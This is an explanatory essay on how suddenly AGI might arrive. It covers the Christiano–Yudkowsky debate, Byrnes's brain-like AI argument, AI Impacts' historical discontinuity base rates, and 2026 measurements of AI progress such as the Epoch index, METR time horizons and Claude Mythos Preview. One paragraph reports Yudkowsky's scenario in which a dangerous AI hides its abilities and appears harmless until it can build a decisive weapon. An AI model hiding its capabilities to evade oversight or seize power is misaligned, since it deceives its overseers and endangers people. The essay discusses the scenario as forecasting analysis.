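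This reply works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is. AI developers do not know exactly what a system needs to replace a research team, so they can't adjust their spending to match. The reply also concerns cost-effectiveness, which is a poor measure of danger. AI Impacts notes that nuclear weapons greatly increased explosive power per unit of mass without an obvious jump in cost-effectiveness.

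Human ability might be a threshold, because AI slightly better than people could take over work that AI slightly worse than people could not. AI Impacts doubts this because people vary widely in skill, and AI will overtake them at different times in different tasks. Computers also help people before they replace them. Drivers used electronic navigation long before cars could drive themselves. But some advantages, such as a computer's faster reactions, are hard to share with a human driver.

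Another proposed threshold is universality, the point at which an AI can keep learning anything it needs. Christiano expected developers to reach this early if it is valuable, because they would accept slower or more expensive systems to get it. The first universal systems would therefore be weak. Yudkowsky found this plausible but denied that it implies a long delay between the first universal system and a dangerous one. The first universal system might also be far better than early humans at some things, such as writing code.

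Self-improvement might have a threshold too. Christiano argued that AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, whose multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 reduces the reaction to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while a factor of 1.001 makes it about 22,000 times larger.

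In a nuclear chain reaction, a tiny increase in the multiplication factor can decide whether growth continues at all, but the reaction does not jump when the factor passes 1. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction takes almost 700 generations to double. That can be very quick in a reactor, where each generation lasts a small fraction of a second. If each generation of AI took months to develop, people would have time to notice that the factor had passed 1.

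### One project far ahead

If one project got far ahead of its rivals, AGI could also arrive abruptly, at least for everyone else. Yudkowsky expected AGI to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale, and thought one laboratory might be the only one that knew how to combine all the parts. He suggested that DeepMind had been in this position with AlphaFold 2. Christiano replied that go programs and protein prediction had attracted little investment, whereas anyone who builds AGI will have to beat an industry that has already invested trillions.

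Yudkowsky did not think rivals would help much even if they were only six months behind, because a system 90% as advanced might have far less than 90% of the power. His reply depends on one of the other mechanisms. If capability grows smoothly with effort, a rival six months behind has a somewhat weaker system, and no one is surprised by what the leader can do.

The public record for late 2026 fits Christiano's picture better. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. Astra scored above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but it led only on mathematics benchmarks, not on software engineering. However, such rankings show little about unreleased models, and a secret lead would surprise people most.

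Christiano said that even on his own assumptions, a jump would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. All the progress they had held back could then come at once.

### The output-doubling test

Christiano wanted a test that would show which side was right. Under his definition, as quoted by AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one.

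A smoothly accelerating economy can easily finish a four-year doubling of output before its first one-year doubling starts. Suppose output is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. Output then doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The first four-year doubling starts eight years before *T* and ends four years before it. The first one-year doubling starts two years before *T*, two years after the four-year doubling ends. This is the simplest form of hyperbolic growth, the kind Christiano expected. Real growth would have to level off before *T*.

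Because the test does not mention AGI, it mixes AGI's arrival with the speed of progress afterwards. If AGI appeared without warning, but a chip shortage limited the economy to one four-year doubling before growth became any faster, the result would count as a slow takeoff. If AI improved steadily for decades while regulators kept it out of most industries, and output then doubled in a year once they let it in, the result would fail the test for a slow takeoff. And if output never doubles within a year, the test has no end point.

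A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can still lead to an intelligence explosion. He told Yudkowsky that AI would at some point double the productivity of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take only six months, and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the first would fit within a year. Christiano argued that AI will overtake human researchers when the two are making progress at about the same speed, so the explosion will start from a familiar pace.

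Yudkowsky expected almost no economic warning. He predicted growth of around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Much of his reasoning was that institutions, rather than technology, would limit AI's effect on the economy. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months, and AI that builds houses can't add much to output where the law prevents construction. But a dangerous AI would not wait for permission, and it might hide its abilities until it could act without risk to itself. In an example in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, an AI has an IQ of 200 and needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best strategy is to appear harmless for a year.

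These are good reasons to doubt that economic growth will give a warning, but most of them are compatible with gradual technical progress. Christiano accepted part of the objection. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, limited all AI research, Christiano said his prediction would have been wrong.

### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

Byrnes expects both an abrupt arrival and fast improvement, and his argument combines a missing component with a threshold. His evidence in *Foom & Doom 1* is the human cortex, which he regards as a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for the whole brain fit into a small genome, and people have learned farming, science and rocketry with the same brain design. Nobody yet knows how the algorithm works. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple algorithm,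 much more powerful than current ones, has yet to be discovered, and that language models do not have it.

Byrnes expects the new method to look unimpressive until late. Language models acquire abilities quickly by imitating human writing, but he thinks imitation limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would attract little attention or money until it could do something language models could not. By then, he argues, developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. He guesses that the remaining step to superintelligence would take between zero and two years, and that a single training run might cover all of it. The developers might still be testing the system when it became superintelligent, in which case nobody outside would have used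 a weaker version.

Byrnes's argument for an abrupt arrival depends little on AI improving itself. Bostrom describes the speed of progress as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Many people who expect rapid progress think automated researchers will hugely increase the effort. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low with the right method, so a small group could make the whole jump with little help from AI.

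The reader who replied to Byrnes objects that the new method will have weak versions too. Developers could combine them with language models, train them partly by imitation, and make up for their inefficiency with more hardware. Byrnes himself expects the finished method to need less than a thousandth of the computing power that went into training language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the finished method would need less than 2 × 10²². A version 1,000 times less efficient would still need no more computing power to train than GPT-4 did, and it could be in use well before anyone built superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

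How long a new method takes to go from useful to overwhelming depends on how quickly developers improve it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes collects three estimates of how fast the computing power that language models need for a given performance has fallen. They imply that it halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement, which is about ten halvings, takes five to seven years. Byrnes argues that improvements accumulate this slowly because language models depend on data and computing power, and that the same would not apply to brain-like AI. He also expects the enormous existing literature on the brain to help developers who get stuck. If he is wrong about either, the new method could spend years being useful but not yet overwhelming.

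Byrnes asks his critics what obstacle would let a system do impressive work but keep developers from making it superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of research. Inefficiency is a reasonable answer, because an AI that needs a data centre to match one expert is impressive but hard to run in large numbers. However, nobody can confirm that this will be the obstacle for a method that does not yet exist.

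### How the arguments fit language models up to late 2026

In 2021 Yudkowsky challenged the other side to describe an AI general enough to have a large economic effect but unable to improve itself into something far more powerful, which he thought nobody had done concretely. Language models are now a concrete example. Christiano had predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming long before the most dramatic changes. That is close to what happened, and it is the best evidence so far for his claim that weaker but useful AI comes first. His economic prediction remains unsettled. World output still grows by only a few per cent a year, as Yudkowsky expected, and the four-year doubling of output that Christiano predicted has not begun.

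New methods have sped up AI progress without producing AGI in one step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributes it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. This supports the expectation that new methods will blend into existing ones. But reasoning models are still language models, so they are weak evidence about a method as different as the one Byrnes has in mind.

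Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain ordinary research aids, comparable to search engines and programming software, has done badly. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests a much larger role. Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, still unproven in 2025, to show that an idea can stay hidden for decades despite a large prize. A proof found with AI followed in November 2026. The proof does not undermine his point that elegant ideas can be hard to find, but it makes it more likely that AI will help find the new method, in which case the method would appear in a world that already had very capable AI.

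Byrnes's central claim is harder to test. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he maintains that language models lack, and always will lack, a human ability to figure things out over long periods. He thinks reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, only adjusts knowledge that the models took from people. AlphaZero, in contrast, surpassed centuries of human knowledge about chess and go in 72-hour training runs. He says mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand the models' new results using concepts they already have, so the models have not built a new body of knowledge as AlphaZero did. But he admits that it is difficult to turn the missing ability into predictions about what future models will fail to do, so new successes can make his view less plausible but can hardly refute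 it.

Better language models would also affect how abruptly AGI arrives in his scenario. A brain-like method would attract attention only after doing something they cannot, which becomes harder as they improve. The method could therefore stay obscure for longer and be closer to superintelligence when people notice it. But language models would already be doing much of what it could do, so the jump in AI's overall abilities would be smaller.

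## How often past technologies made sudden jumps

AI Impacts answered several of the arguments for an abrupt arrival by pointing out that few inventions cause large jumps. It called the base rate "extremely low" before it had finished its count. The rate from the full count is higher, by an amount that depends on how one converts the count into a probability.

### How to size a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) compares each new record with the trend before it. In its worked example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development has now taken it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. When a measure grows by a percentage each year, the researchers calculate how long it would have taken to reach the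 new value at the old percentage rate.

The method subtracts the years that have passed, so catching up after a standstill does not count as a jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a century without progress, after which all the progress expected in that time comes at once, and the size of that jump is zero. Christiano thought a jump very likely if people held back AI research and then changed their minds, but this method might not count it.

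AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and anything longer "large". It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend. It did not count Columbus's second voyage as robust, although the voyage crossed the Atlantic at a speed that the earlier trend would have taken another 1,465 years to reach. AI Impacts had only two earlier crossings to compare it with, one of them from around the year 1000, which was too little to establish a trend.

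### Ten events in 38 trends

The group collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by offering a bounty for them. It then studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, choosing those that looked likely to contain jumps and had usable data. Twenty of the trends had a discontinuity of at least ten years, and twelve of the 38 (32%) had one that was large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust discontinuities, and some of these events caused them in more than one trend.

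| Event | What jumped | Approximate years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
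| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

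AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Early gunpowder rated about 0.5 and the best explosive of 1942 rated 1.85, which is growth of roughly 0.1% a year over more than a thousand years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki rated about 4,500. At the earlier growth rate, that 2,400-fold increase would have taken about 6,800 years. If growth is instead assumed to be linear between the same two points, it would have taken about 3.8 million years. The jump is huge on either assumption, but its size in years depends mostly on which curve is used.

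Whether a technology made a sudden jump depends heavily on the measure. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 per ton. The same explosive power from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to produce, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is included. These figures are rough, and the TNT figure excludes the rest of the bomb, but they don't suggest that the first nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power per dollar. The weapons did increase the damage one aircraft could do to a city.

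AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improving AI to a reactor is unrelated to this jump.

People who understood the physics had about six years' notice of nuclear weapons, a jump worth 7,000 years of progress. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* reports that most physicists came to believe from about 1939 that such weapons were plausible, and that the United States then spent roughly 1% of a year's output on building them.

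**Messages across the Atlantic.** Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* records that the first telegraph cable lasted only six weeks. It took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The first cable was therefore an enormous jump, but only for short messages. The second cable carried short messages almost 80 times as fast as the first.

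Grace explains the jump in travel speed by a threshold. Aircraft could not set a record for crossing the ocean until they had a range of some 1,600 miles, which they reached in 1919. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By 1919 aircraft were about four times as fast as the liners, so sixteen years of gradual improvement entered the record at once.

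Anyone who followed the range and speed of aircraft could have seen this coming. The same is true of the intercontinental missile, which has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean unpowered. These cases support the argument that AI could improve steadily without much practical effect and then pass a threshold. They also suggest that people can foresee such a jump if they measure the right things and know where the threshold is.

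Neither of the two AI trends in the study, image recognition and chess, jumped ahead by even ten years of progress at its previous rate. In the first two years of ImageNet, an annual image-labelling contest, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the pictures. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this less than ten years ahead of the trend, although two years of results are barely enough to establish one. AlexNet mattered mainly because it persuaded researchers to switch to deep learning, an effect that error rates don't measure.

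Chess is better evidence because ratings of chess programs cover 1984 to 2018. Progress was so smooth that a small jump in 2007 stands out. But chess programs are narrow, and many people were already trying to improve them, so their history is weak evidence about a new kind of AI that few people are working on.

### Four base rates from the same data

AI Impacts calculates several rates for large, robust discontinuities.

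| Rate | All 38 trends | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trends that had one | 32% | 100% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Share of new data points that were one | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of total progress that came from them | 14% | 38% |

The rates differ so much because they measure different things. If a measure rises by one unit a year for 99 years and by 101 units in the hundredth, the last step is a 100-year discontinuity. The trend contains a jump, but only one year in a hundred and one record in a hundred had one, and just over half of all the progress happened in that step.

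The share of progress made in jumps is the most suitable of the four rates, because AGI corresponds to a level of ability and the question is whether AI will pass that level during a jump. In the example, a level picked at random has about an even chance of lying inside the jump. Grace gives a 14% chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large, robust discontinuity.

The other three rates can be too high or too low. The 32% figure is too high because it can include jumps centuries before or after the point of interest. The yearly rate implies about a 2% chance of a jump in the next 20 years, but that includes jumps that don't take AI past human level. The yearly rate also depends on how far back the data go. Pooling all the years of all the trends lowers it from 0.1% to about 0.02%, because a few trends include thousands of years with hardly any records.

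Even the 14% is hard to apply to AI, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress. If a measure doubles every year, a 100-year discontinuity means multiplying it by about 10³⁰ in one step. One commenter discussing these base rates imagined a secret American project that spends $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost $100 million. Given how fast computing power for AI was growing, even this 10,000-fold leap would be slightly less than four years ahead of trend. It would not count as even a moderate discontinuity, but it could easily catch safety researchers unprepared, so a low rate of 100-year jumps is only weak reassurance about AI.

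### Sempere's sample of 50 technologies

AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps, so it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common they are. The researcher Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably did not have jumps in mind. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever made a sudden jump. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called the jump big for 12 of the 50 technologies (24%), including aviation, nuclear technology, printing, radar and the transistor.

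Sempere considered 12 of 50 technologies plausible candidates for a big jump, and guessed that a thorough investigation would find a large, robust discontinuity, in AI Impacts' sense, in a third of them. That would be 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied seven of the 12 and found such discontinuities in three. Applying that proportion to all 12 gives about five, so Sempere's guess seems reasonable, though seven cases are very few.

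Combining the two studies gives a way to correct the 14% for selection. If 8% to 10% of technologies have a large, robust jump, and such jumps account for 38% of the progress where they occur, then a given level of progress has a 3% to 4% chance of arriving in such a jump. Using all of Sempere's big jumps instead gives 9%. This calculation is rough because a technology is broader than a trend and includes many things one could measure. But it suggests that much of the 14% comes from the choice of trends.

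Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some time, and to about 2% a year if AI is a technology that has discontinuities. He said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way. One of his reasons was that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, but critics answered that it had continued existing trends in both spending and performance.

### Which jumps count

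The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Sempere's 24% fairly reasonable as the chance of a big jump somewhere in a field's history, but disputed several of the cases. Some marked the start of a technology. The first aeroplane made flight possible, but it had little practical use and few people had been trying to build one. In other cases, nobody had been trying to increase the quantity that jumped. Petroleum use soared once people had a reason to switch to it, as happens whenever a new technology overtakes an old one. Shah would have been more impressed by a jump in people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances. The transistor Sempere cited was at first slower and less reliable than its rivals, and another commenter pointed out that computing power per dollar kept improving at almost the same rate after its invention.

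Shah argues that people who work hard on a problem find the easy improvements early, which leaves fewer large ones to find all at once. He accepted printing as a real jump partly because few people had tried to improve how books were copied. He expected fewer jumps in AI because a lot of effort already goes into it.

AI Impacts' data fit this argument. The data separate features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its main job, such as the cotton a gin can process per worker per day. Of 16 trends in product features, 11 had a discontinuity equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate, counting discontinuities that were not robust. None of the six trends in product performance did. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference is large. People will pay for a better cotton gin every year, whereas the *Great Eastern*, by far the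 largest ship in the world, lost money for years because there was too little demand for it.

How reassuring this record is depends on which measures of AI matter. General usefulness is a measure of performance, so a jump in it would be unusual by this record. But another participant in the discussion objected that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter, even if the average didn't jump. The chance of at least one jump grows with the number of such abilities. If there were ten, each with an independent 5% chance of a jump, it would be about 40%. Real abilities tend to improve together, so the true figure would be lower.

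### Drawing the trend

AI Impacts' figures also depend on judgment about how each trend would have continued. The researchers assumed that trends were linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else. On that assumption, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of British warships, which the group used as a proxy for all ships, had been growing more like a hyperbola, the kind of accelerating curve that Christiano expects for the world economy. Against a hyperbola, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead, and the smaller jumps among the warships disappear. However, ship size on that hyperbola would have become infinite by the late 1860s, and nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years.

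Requiring jumps to be robust excludes false alarms, but it may also exclude real jumps that were poorly recorded. The printing press, for example, did not count because AI Impacts estimated the number of books at intervals of 50 or 100 years, and the rise after the press was not much bigger than those in nearby centuries. Sempere thought this showed that the requirement was too strict.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) has carried a note about uncorrected errors since January 2023, though the group thinks its finding of a smooth trend probably still holds. Grace expected many details of the study to be wrong, but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events. She concluded that large discontinuities were not very common, but more common than she had thought.

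### Whether AGI belongs with bridges and telegraphs

In 2021, Shah and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky, argued about whether the history of other technologies is relevant to AGI, a question that better data would not settle. Shah started from a probability of about 5% for a huge jump at the point where AI first reaches human level, and he saw nothing about AI that should move him far from that. His estimate is compatible with a 24% chance of a jump at some time, because human level is only one point in the history of AI.

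Bensinger gave such statistics almost no weight. He imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that entirely new physics would one day produce bombs able to destroy cities. The history of ships and buildings would hardly help that person estimate the bombs' power, which depends on the physics. He argued that the effect of the first AGI likewise depends on how intelligence works, and that the one known case of general intelligence, humanity, did take over the world.

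Shah agreed that new physics would be a good reason to abandon the base rate, but he doubted that AGI involved anything comparable, since he saw no reason to think the human brain was fundamentally different from existing neural networks. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added that many start-ups have plausible technical stories about how they will transform an industry, but almost none succeed. If a good story were enough to set the base rate aside, he would have to believe far too many of them.

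Karnofsky's point is a good reason to start from the base rate, but how readily to depart from it depends on the theoretical arguments. Someone who thinks AGI will be a larger version of today's systems has little reason to go far above the historical rate. But if they accept Byrnes's case for an undiscovered, brain-like algorithm, which would be a discovery comparable to new physics, they should give the history of technologies such as bridges much less weight.

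The record is almost no evidence of how fast AI will improve after AGI. In every case, people did the research both before and after the jump, so none includes the feedback that would drive an intelligence explosion. Sharp changes in the rate of progress occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a discontinuity. After the jump in superconductors, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace warned that this link was a quick observation that needed checking, and there are counterexamples. A rapid series of pyramids followed Djoser's, but then nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years.

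## Whether measured AI progress has been smooth

AI Impacts could study only two trends in AI itself, image recognition and chess, both narrow abilities. Researchers now have two measures that cover a wider range of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many standard tests, called benchmarks, into one score. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Both show AI improving steadily for long stretches, with a change of pace around 2024 and a disputed jump in April 2026.

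### How the two measures work

A single benchmark is a poor guide to a long trend, because a test that challenges one year's best models is often too easy for the next year's. Epoch AI gets round this by estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply scores rise with ability. If *D* is 150 and *s* is 0.2, models with abilities of 140, 150 and 160 should score 12%, 50% and 88%. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can compare two models that have no test in common. Epoch set the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale,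 so steady progress should appear as a straight line over time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the time they need as a measure of difficulty. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent usually works several times faster than the professionals did.

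From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. They also found that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

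When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points in a year would mean the time horizon doubled about every four months, so the two measures show fairly similar rates of recent progress.

### Telling a jump from a faster trend

Suppose the ECI has been rising by 14 points a year and a new model scores 7 points above that trend. If this is a one-off jump, later models will stay 7 points above the old trend, or six months ahead of it. If the pace has doubled to 28 points a year, a model released six months after the change will also be 7 points above the old trend, but one released after a year will be 14 points above it. Charts of the time horizon usually use a logarithmic scale. On such a chart, a jump multiplies the time horizon once and doesn't change the doubling time, while a faster trend shortens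 the doubling time.

A single model above the trend line could reflect either a one-time jump or a faster trend. The difference matters for safety work because a jump takes away a fixed amount of preparation time, while a faster trend keeps taking away more.

### The change of pace in 2024

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score among reasoning models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. On the day o1-mini appeared, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above its line for other models, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. That is large for the AI industry but far short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

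Progress since then has been even. Thirteen reasoning models each set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, and all of them were within about 2.2 points, or just under two months of progress, of the straight line Epoch fitted to them. The fit is partly automatic because the line was drawn through these same models, but a large jump by any of them would still have stood out.

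The date and shape of the change are less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* placed it in April 2024, before any reasoning model was available, and found a smaller acceleration in the time horizon that October. Epoch AI later compared four measures. On three of them, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted new results best, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for such conditions. The other three consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

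The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that the faster pace of growth, tenfold a year, would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR's figure for November 2026 is still tenfold a year.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected partners because it was so good at attacking software. The company calculates its own version of the ECI from a different set of benchmarks, including private ones. On this version, Anthropic's eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had followed a straight line that rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

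Estimates of six to more than eight months mostly measure how much progress, at the usual pace, Anthropic fitted into the two months since Opus 4.6, rather than how far ahead of schedule the model was. Benjamin Todd's blog puts it at about six months of progress in 2.2 months, which would put the model a little under four months ahead. The highest figure comes from a line that Anthropic fitted with a bend at Opus 4.6. The line was 4.28 times as steep after the bend as before, and two months at that pace equal 8.6 months at the old one. When Anthropic put the bend one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the line was only 1.86 times as steep after it. The estimate depends too heavily on where the bend is placed to support a forecast.

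The jump almost disappears on the public index. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, used published results to reconstruct a score of about 160.4. That is one month ahead of the trend for all companies, with a range from one month behind to almost four months ahead. A different choice of benchmarks put it two months ahead.

One reason for the gap is that Anthropic's line contains only its own models, which used to score below OpenAI's. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the overall trend in November 2025, Opus 4.6 was 2 points below it, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June 2026. Anthropic's best public score thus rose about 23 points a year, while the overall record rose 14. Much of the apparent break in Anthropic's progress could be the company catching up with its rivals and narrowly passing them. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the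 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the comparison but still counts Mythos Preview as a break. He argues that if something about Claude models had always held them back on this index, Mythos Preview presumably had the same handicap and overcame it.

Inconsistent dating adds to the problem. The sceptical analysis notes that it dated every other model from its general release, but Mythos Preview from its announcement. The overall trend reached 160.4 at the end of April, so a general release three weeks after the announcement would have put the model exactly on the trend line.

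### Why the cyber tests disagreed

Mythos Preview was best known for its cyber skills, but the first estimates also showed these close to trend. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the available tests and put the model less than a month ahead of trend, slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend (90% range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

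Epoch gives two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. The best models were also already close to the highest possible score on many of the tests. On CyberGym, for example, which tests whether a model can crash programs through known weaknesses, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The sceptical analysis used these similar scores as its best evidence against a large jump, but Epoch suspects that scores on the test can't go much higher. The gap became visible when researchers released harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

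These tests mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious weaknesses rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same bugs. Mythos Preview found one minor bug in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned.

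### Larger model, faster trend or measurement error

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the company's old trend, within the usual scatter. If Mythos Preview had already sped up Anthropic's research enough to matter, Opus 4.7 might have scored well above the trend. However, there was little time for that to happen, just the nine days plus whatever time staff had used Mythos Preview internally.

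One simple explanation for the jump is model size. Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models, and Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers rather than to help from AI. On this explanation, the jump happened once, and the smaller Opus models continued on their own trend.

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which suggests a faster trend. At that rate, they would be about 6 points above the old trend by early April 2026, almost exactly where Mythos Preview stood. Its score therefore fits a faster trend as well as it fits a one-off jump. Only scores from later models can distinguish the two. By October 2026, Anthropic would still be about 6 points above its old trend after a one-off jump, but about 12 points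 above it if the trend is faster.

The later models support the faster trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models METR examined rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that these models account for the difference between METR's figure of 1.9 and Anthropic's earlier published figure of 1.7. It also reports METR's reservations that the tests cover work that is easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

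The public record shows no such acceleration across the industry up to August. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and no model released by mid-August beat it. Claude Opus 5 came closest with 161.6 in late July, when the trend line had reached 163.7. Extending the line to mid-November gives about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so a new leader would have needed to score more than 174 to be clearly above the trend.

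Measurement error cannot explain a full year of faster progress at Anthropic, but it makes the size of any single jump very uncertain. The 90% range for Fable 5's score, 159.3 to 165.8, covers over five months of progress at the current pace, about as much as the jump in dispute. The time horizon is even less precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The top of that range is almost four doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress. When METR measured an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours.

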